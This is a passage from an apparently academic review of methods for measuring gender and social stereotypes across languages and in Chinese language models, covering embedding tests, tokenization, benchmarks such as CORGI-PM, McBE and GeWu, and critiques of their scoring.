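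Comparing rank order takes the least work. Suppose "nurse", "teacher", "lawyer" and "driver" score 0.30, 0.15, −0.05 and −0.20 in one language, and 0.12, 0.06, −0.02 and −0.08 in another. By the average size of the scores, the first language is two and a half times as biased. But the occupations are in the same order in both, and every score in the second language is 0.4 times the corresponding score in the first, which noisier vectors could produce. If "lawyer" ranked above "nurse" in the second language, noise that shrinks every score by the same proportion could not explain it, and the difference would be worth investigating. Zhou and colleagues made a comparison of this kind and found a rank correlation of 0.45 between Spanish and English occupations. Such a comparison can show where the stereotypes in two languages differ, but not which language is more biased overall.

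### Why a ranking of languages is unsound

In *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language …*, Napp (2023) made the largest attempt to compare whole languages, running the three gender tests on 82 languages from Wikipedia and 75 from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The combined stereotype score correlated at 0.67 with a measure of the associated country's individualism and at 0.54 with its national income. In the career–family test on Common Crawl text, for example, English scored 0.042 and Bengali −0.003.

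The scores from Wikipedia and Common Crawl correlated at only 0.59. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the two sources would give two randomly chosen languages the same order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the science–arts test alone, the correlation was 0.42, which lowers this to about 64%. The choice of word list adds more uncertainty, since scores from an alternative list correlated with the originals at 0.80 for careers and 0.74 for science. A language's exact rank in such a table is therefore almost meaningless.

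A broad trend can still be detected through this much noise if the noise is unrelated to wealth, but here the two may be related. Languages of poorer countries tend to have less text online and worse machine translation, which Napp relied on, and both should push scores towards zero. Bengali could then look less stereotyped than English because its vectors or word list are worse. Napp found the same trend among OECD countries alone and among the largest contributors to Wikipedia, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Running the flowers–insects test in each language would roughly measure how well its vectors and translations work.

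In *Bias Beyond English*, Zhou and Lu (2025) found that the language model Qwen 2.5 had a bias score of 26.4 in Chinese and 13.0 in Thai, which the model doesn't officially support. They conclude that the model's Thai was too poor for its biases to show.

To compare languages with national statistics, researchers must also assign each language to a country. Napp chose the country whose residents contribute most to that language's Wikipedia. This works for Danish, but no single country fits Chinese Wikipedia, whose editors mostly live outside the mainland. Even the correlation of 0.48 that Lewis and Lupyan found would correctly predict which of two languages' speakers have the stronger implicit association only about two times in three. That supports a claim about 25 languages taken together, but it is far too weak to show that Turkish speakers, for example, are more biased than German speakers.

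## Measuring the same biases in Chinese language models

A static embedding gives 医生 (doctor) one vector and therefore one gender score. A language model computes a new vector for the word in every sentence, so the score can differ between a sentence about a maternity ward and one about a battlefield. Researchers can still average the vectors over many sentences and compute a gender direction, as Xiao and Li did for Spanish and French. But companies that sell access to a model usually keep its vectors private, and *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for testing with prompts instead. Most tests now compare the probabilities that a model gives to different sentences, ask it to choose an answer, or score text that it writes.

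### Tokens in place of words

Training a language model doesn't require jieba, because the model has its own tokenizer, which cuts text into words, parts of words or single characters. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. The joins depend only on frequency, and *Segment First or Comprehend First?* (2025) points out that the resulting tokens may not match units of meaning. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) found that ordinary byte-pair encoding agreed less well with hand-divided Chinese text than versions that also used the predictability of neighbouring characters.

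Chinese tokens are short. When Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tokenizes Chinese Wikipedia, 64% of the tokens are single characters, according to *One Byte, One Token* (2026). The average token has 3.84 bytes, and a Chinese character usually takes three, so a token holds about 1.3 characters.

In word2vec, splitting 医生 ("doctor") into 医 and 生 would leave no vector for the word. A language model combines the two characters as it processes the sentence, so the split matters much less. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested this by giving Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct Chinese text split into single characters instead of the tokens it was trained on. The model's score fell only from 77.8 to 74.2 on exam questions and from 78.8 to 76.8 on school mathematics. These results suggest that segmentation is no longer a major source of error, though the tests didn't measure bias.

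Marked forms such as 女医生 (woman doctor) cause two problems in word2vec, and language models are likely to avoid only the first. When jieba keeps 女医生 whole, word2vec learns nothing about 医生 (doctor) from it. A language model's tokenizer is more likely to split the word, which lets the model learn about 医生 from these mentions too. Some tokenizers could still keep it whole, since *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes one that allows Chinese tokens of up to five characters. The second problem is that writers mark gender more often for women than for men, which no tokenizer can change. A model trained on such text may learn that an unmarked 医生 is usually a man. To test this, a researcher could have a model write about a 医生, a 男医生 (male doctor) and a 女医生, then check whether its description of the 医生 is closer to that of the 男医生 or the 女医生. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

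In whole-sentence tests, the other words can also influence the result. *SLING* (2022) gave earlier Chinese models sentences such as "The male baker likes him" and "The male baker likes her". When the baker was female, every model preferred a female object. The preference followed the baker's sex, so a stereotype about bakers can't explain it. Pronoun tests therefore need sentences with no other gender clues, or equal numbers of male and female clues.

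### From scored words to labelled sentences

To build CORGI-PM, a 2023 collection of sentences, Zhang and colleagues computed the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he" both in static Chinese word vectors and in two language models, ERNIE and a Chinese version of BERT. They used this difference to find words with a strong gender lean, pulled sentences containing those words from large text collections, and scored the sentences in the same way. People then decided whether each selected sentence was biased. They sorted the biased sentences into stereotypes about activities and careers, stereotyped descriptions, and openly stated attitudes, and rewrote them without the bias.

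The paper gives the total as 32,900 sentences, but its 22,500 unbiased and 5,200 biased sentences add up to only 27,700. The larger figure probably counts sentences with several kinds of bias more than once. By the smaller total, annotators found bias in just 19% of the sentences. Nearly all of them had been chosen by score as likely cases, so a strong gender lean is a poor sign that a sentence is biased. For example, "She is a nurse" contains a word with a strong lean but states a fact about one person. The collection can't be used to measure how much bias the scores miss, because the sentences left out would mostly have gone unchecked.

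Recognising biased sentences is easier than identifying the kind of bias they contain. Of the language models that Zhang and colleagues trained on CORGI-PM, the best reached an F1 of 0.84 for detection, but none exceeded 0.57 for classification. A Chinese competition in 2025 set the same tasks of detecting, classifying and rewriting biased sentences. *From Detection to Mitigation* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came fourth, with an average score of 47.90%, in which several fine-tuned language models voted on the answer.

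### Two benchmarks written for China

CORGI-PM tests whether a model can detect bias in other people's sentences. Measuring a model's own preferences requires items that offer it alternatives. *McBE* (Lan, Su and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,077 such items. About 52% came from Chinese social media and 36% from surveys and interviews about personal experience. The other 12% are translations from English, French and Russian tests that the team judged to fit Chinese culture. None of the 402 items on region, which cover prejudice against people from particular provinces, rural people and outsiders, come from the foreign tests.

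Each item is a sentence with a gap and a list of words to fill it. In one item, a graduate student's first university was "average", "outstanding" or "bad", so the student didn't work very hard. Thirty Chinese graduate students labelled the items, explained the bias and rated its severity.

The first of the five tasks compares the probabilities of the completed sentences:

score = 100 × exp(−1.81 × V),

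where V is the variance of their negative log-likelihoods, which are lower for sentences that the model finds more probable. If three versions have the values 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, then V = 0.027 and the score is 95. With 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, it drops to 74. But a sentence can also be improbable because it contains a rare phrase, so a low score doesn't have to mean prejudice. Comparing the same phrases in a neutral sentence would remove much of this effect.

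In another task, the model chooses the more likely of two versions. In the other three, it has to name the kind of bias, explain it and rate its severity. Lan and colleagues tested 11 models, including DeepSeek-V3, GLM4 and Qwen2.5. The table shows the gender results for four sizes of Qwen2.5, measured in billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A higher score is supposed to mean less bias. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

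| Task | 0.5 | 1.5 | 7 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 88.02 | 89.24 | 89.25 | 89.85 |
| No preferred version | 93.07 | 91.06 | 88.25 | 87.87 |
| Naming the bias | 23.27 | 34.42 | 30.32 | 50.79 |
| Explaining the bias | 69.31 | 75.06 | 77.25 | 78.62 |
| Rating its severity | 60.00 | 53.11 | 75.41 | 83.52 |
| Average | 66.73 | 68.58 | 72.10 | 78.13 |

In Lan and colleagues' results, larger models average 11 points higher than smaller ones only because they do better on the three tasks that test knowledge about prejudice. A model can do well on those tasks and still prefer stereotypes. On the other two tasks, which test the model's own preferences, the average falls slightly as models get larger, from 90.5 to 88.9. These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that smaller models are more biased.

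The comparison between categories has a similar flaw. All models scored better on region than on nationality, but the naming task offers only four labels for region and eleven for nationality. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this task accounts for 13.2 of the 14.3 points between the two averages, and the other scores for the two categories are almost the same.

GeWu, a larger benchmark that Lin, Zhou and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, has 60,192 multiple-choice questions in 14 categories, including household registration and educational qualifications. They took questions from an earlier Chinese test, CBBQ, and had DeepSeek-V3 add detail to the situations. People then checked the results for openly biased wording. In one CBBQ question, the only information is that a company has received applications from a woman and a man, and the task is to choose who is less likely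 to get an interview. In the longer version, the woman has a computer science degree from a leading university and two internships, while the man attended an ordinary college but has developed three popular apps.

The model can choose the man, the woman or "not enough information". Its bias score is one minus the probability it gives to the last answer. The table shows results for four of the 12 models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

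| Model | Gender, short version | Gender, long version | Household registration, short | Household registration, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Household registration had the highest score for nearly every model, and all of the models made a biased choice on the same 13.93% of the questions. Lin and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to be careful about prominent subjects and neglected others. This is plausible. A translated American test would have missed the bias about household registration because it would have no such category.

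The higher scores for the long versions are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues say the added detail reveals hidden bias, but it also gives the model reasons other than sex to choose one person over the other. A model that predicts the man will miss out because of his college gets the same score as one that predicts the woman will miss out because of her sex. The model also has to predict an outcome, so it could choose the woman because it has learned that employers discriminate. Swapping the two CVs would help, because if the model then chose the other person, sex would not explain its answer.

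Random guessing also affects scores on the two benchmarks in opposite ways. A model that guessed would do very well on McBE questions that involve choosing the likelier of two versions, because it would have no consistent preference. On GeWu, where lower is better, it would score 0.67, twice the best model's overall score of about 0.33. A weak model's bias score is therefore not very informative unless the researcher also checks that the model understands the questions.

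### A feminine "they"

In written Chinese, 她们 ("they") refers only to women, while 他们 is the general form. Liu and colleagues used this difference to test whether models write differently about a group when only the pronoun changes.

The study tested ten Chinese models, chosen in July 2025. Five were base models, trained only to continue text: Qwen3-8B-Base, Qwen-7B, Baichuan2-7B-Base, GLM-4-9B and Yi-1.5-6B. The other five were also trained to follow instructions: Qwen3-8B, Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE-4.5-Turbo and Hunyuan-Standard. The models completed each opening phrase, such as 我们是 (we are), 他们是 or 她们是 (both "they are"), 2,000 times. Three programs classified the resulting sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and a fourth rated their toxicity (how rude or disrespectful they are) from 0 to 1.

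Nearly all the models wrote more negatively about "they" than about "we", but many of the differences were small. Toxicity was typically 0.01 to 0.04 higher for "they". It was also higher after the feminine 她们 than after 他们 in several models, mainly base models. The gap between these two pronouns was smaller in the instruction-trained models, and their negative sentiment was about the same for both.

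English has only one form of "they", so an English test would have to make this comparison by adding a word such as "women", which changes more of the sentence. But Chinese has no plural pronoun that refers only to men, so the study compares groups of women with groups of any kind. The result could reflect hostility to women, or it could arise because writers tend to specify women when gender is the subject, including when they write about sexism. One published example, from Yi-1.5-6B, says that "they" (她们) are often labelled "bad women". A toxicity program may rate this sentence as toxic because it contains the insult, even if the sentence criticizes its use. Running the same test with 男人们 (men) and 女人们 (women) would help to separate these explanations.

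Liu and colleagues also studied real Chinese conversations with ChatGPT. Only 65 of the 1,570 sentences about "them" used 她们, too few for a reliable comparison. So the general use of 他, which makes the male end of a static gender direction unreliable, is still a problem when researchers study text that people and models write without a fixed opening.

### Newer models and different answers

Results from tests of 2026 models also depend heavily on the question. In *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, Zhou (2026) asked six models in July 2026 to rate, from 1 to 5, how many people in society hold a given view. The views were 73 stereotypes about gender, region or occupation, and each also appeared with a different group in place of the usual target. For gender, all six models rated the usual version as more widespread.

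| Model | Difference for gender stereotypes |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 1.25 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 1.04 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.50 |

Zhou chose this question because, in a pilot study that asked how plausible a stereotype is, 80% of the ratings were no higher than 2. But a difference above zero may be correct. If more people believe that women drive badly than that men do, accurate estimates should be higher for women. Zhou had no survey of people to compare with the models' answers and acknowledges that the answers don't show what a model itself endorses. The answers also depended on wording. When DeepSeek v4 Pro rated 15 of the stereotypes using three versions of the question, the rank correlations between versions were only 0.18 to 0.47. Adding slang or emoji to the stereotypes lowered the estimates of five of the six models.

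Zhou's second study, *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026), put 29 of these stereotypes into three tasks for five models, including DeepSeek v4 and Kimi-K3. The difference between the groups was 0.80 points when the models estimated how many people held a view. The study estimates that it fell to about 0.28 when they rated how well a statement fitted a group, and to −0.05 when they recommended a decision, such as whether to hire someone. The tasks may not measure the same bias, because most raters in a separate check thought that the decision versions no longer expressed the same claim. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the models reproduce stereotypes without applying them to decisions. In a larger set of hiring, credit and rental decisions, ten of 11 models showed no significant difference, though some estimates were too imprecise to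 rule out a moderate one.

A third approach compares models with people. In January 2026, Choi, Ahn and colleagues told models that they had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and had them fill in a personality questionnaire about the candidate (*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, 2026). On the scale for emotionality, which includes anxiety and sentimentality, the gap between women and men was 0.65 standard deviations when people in Hong Kong described themselves. In Chinese, the models' gap was 0.11 for DeepSeek, 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.35 for GPT-5.2 and 1.52 for Claude Opus 4.5.

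These numbers have different units, so they can't be compared directly. The human standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other, while the model's measures how much its answers vary over 400 runs of the same prompt. A model that gives nearly the same answer each time can therefore have a large effect size even if its average ratings of women and men are close. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues gave a similar warning about WEAT, whose effect sizes describe variation among words. The comparison between models has the same weakness, so it would help to also report average differences in points on the questionnaire. DeepSeek's low result is compatible with Zhou's higher one, because Choi and colleagues asked for the model's own description of a person, while Zhou asked what other people believe.

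### What static embeddings are still good for

Static vectors remain useful when the question is about a body of text rather than a model. Researchers can train them on a few million words, which makes it possible to build a separate set for each year or decade, as Ma and colleagues and Wang and Zhang did with the *People's Daily*. Training a current language model takes far more text than a newspaper prints in a year. Researchers could ask an existing model about the 1970s, but its answers would also draw on later writing.

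They are also a quick way to search a large collection for passages that people should read, which is how Zhang and colleagues used them for CORGI-PM. A wrong score does limited harm there, because an annotator can reject the sentence. In a historical study, nobody reads most of the text, so the choice of corpus, word list and gender direction directly affects the conclusion.
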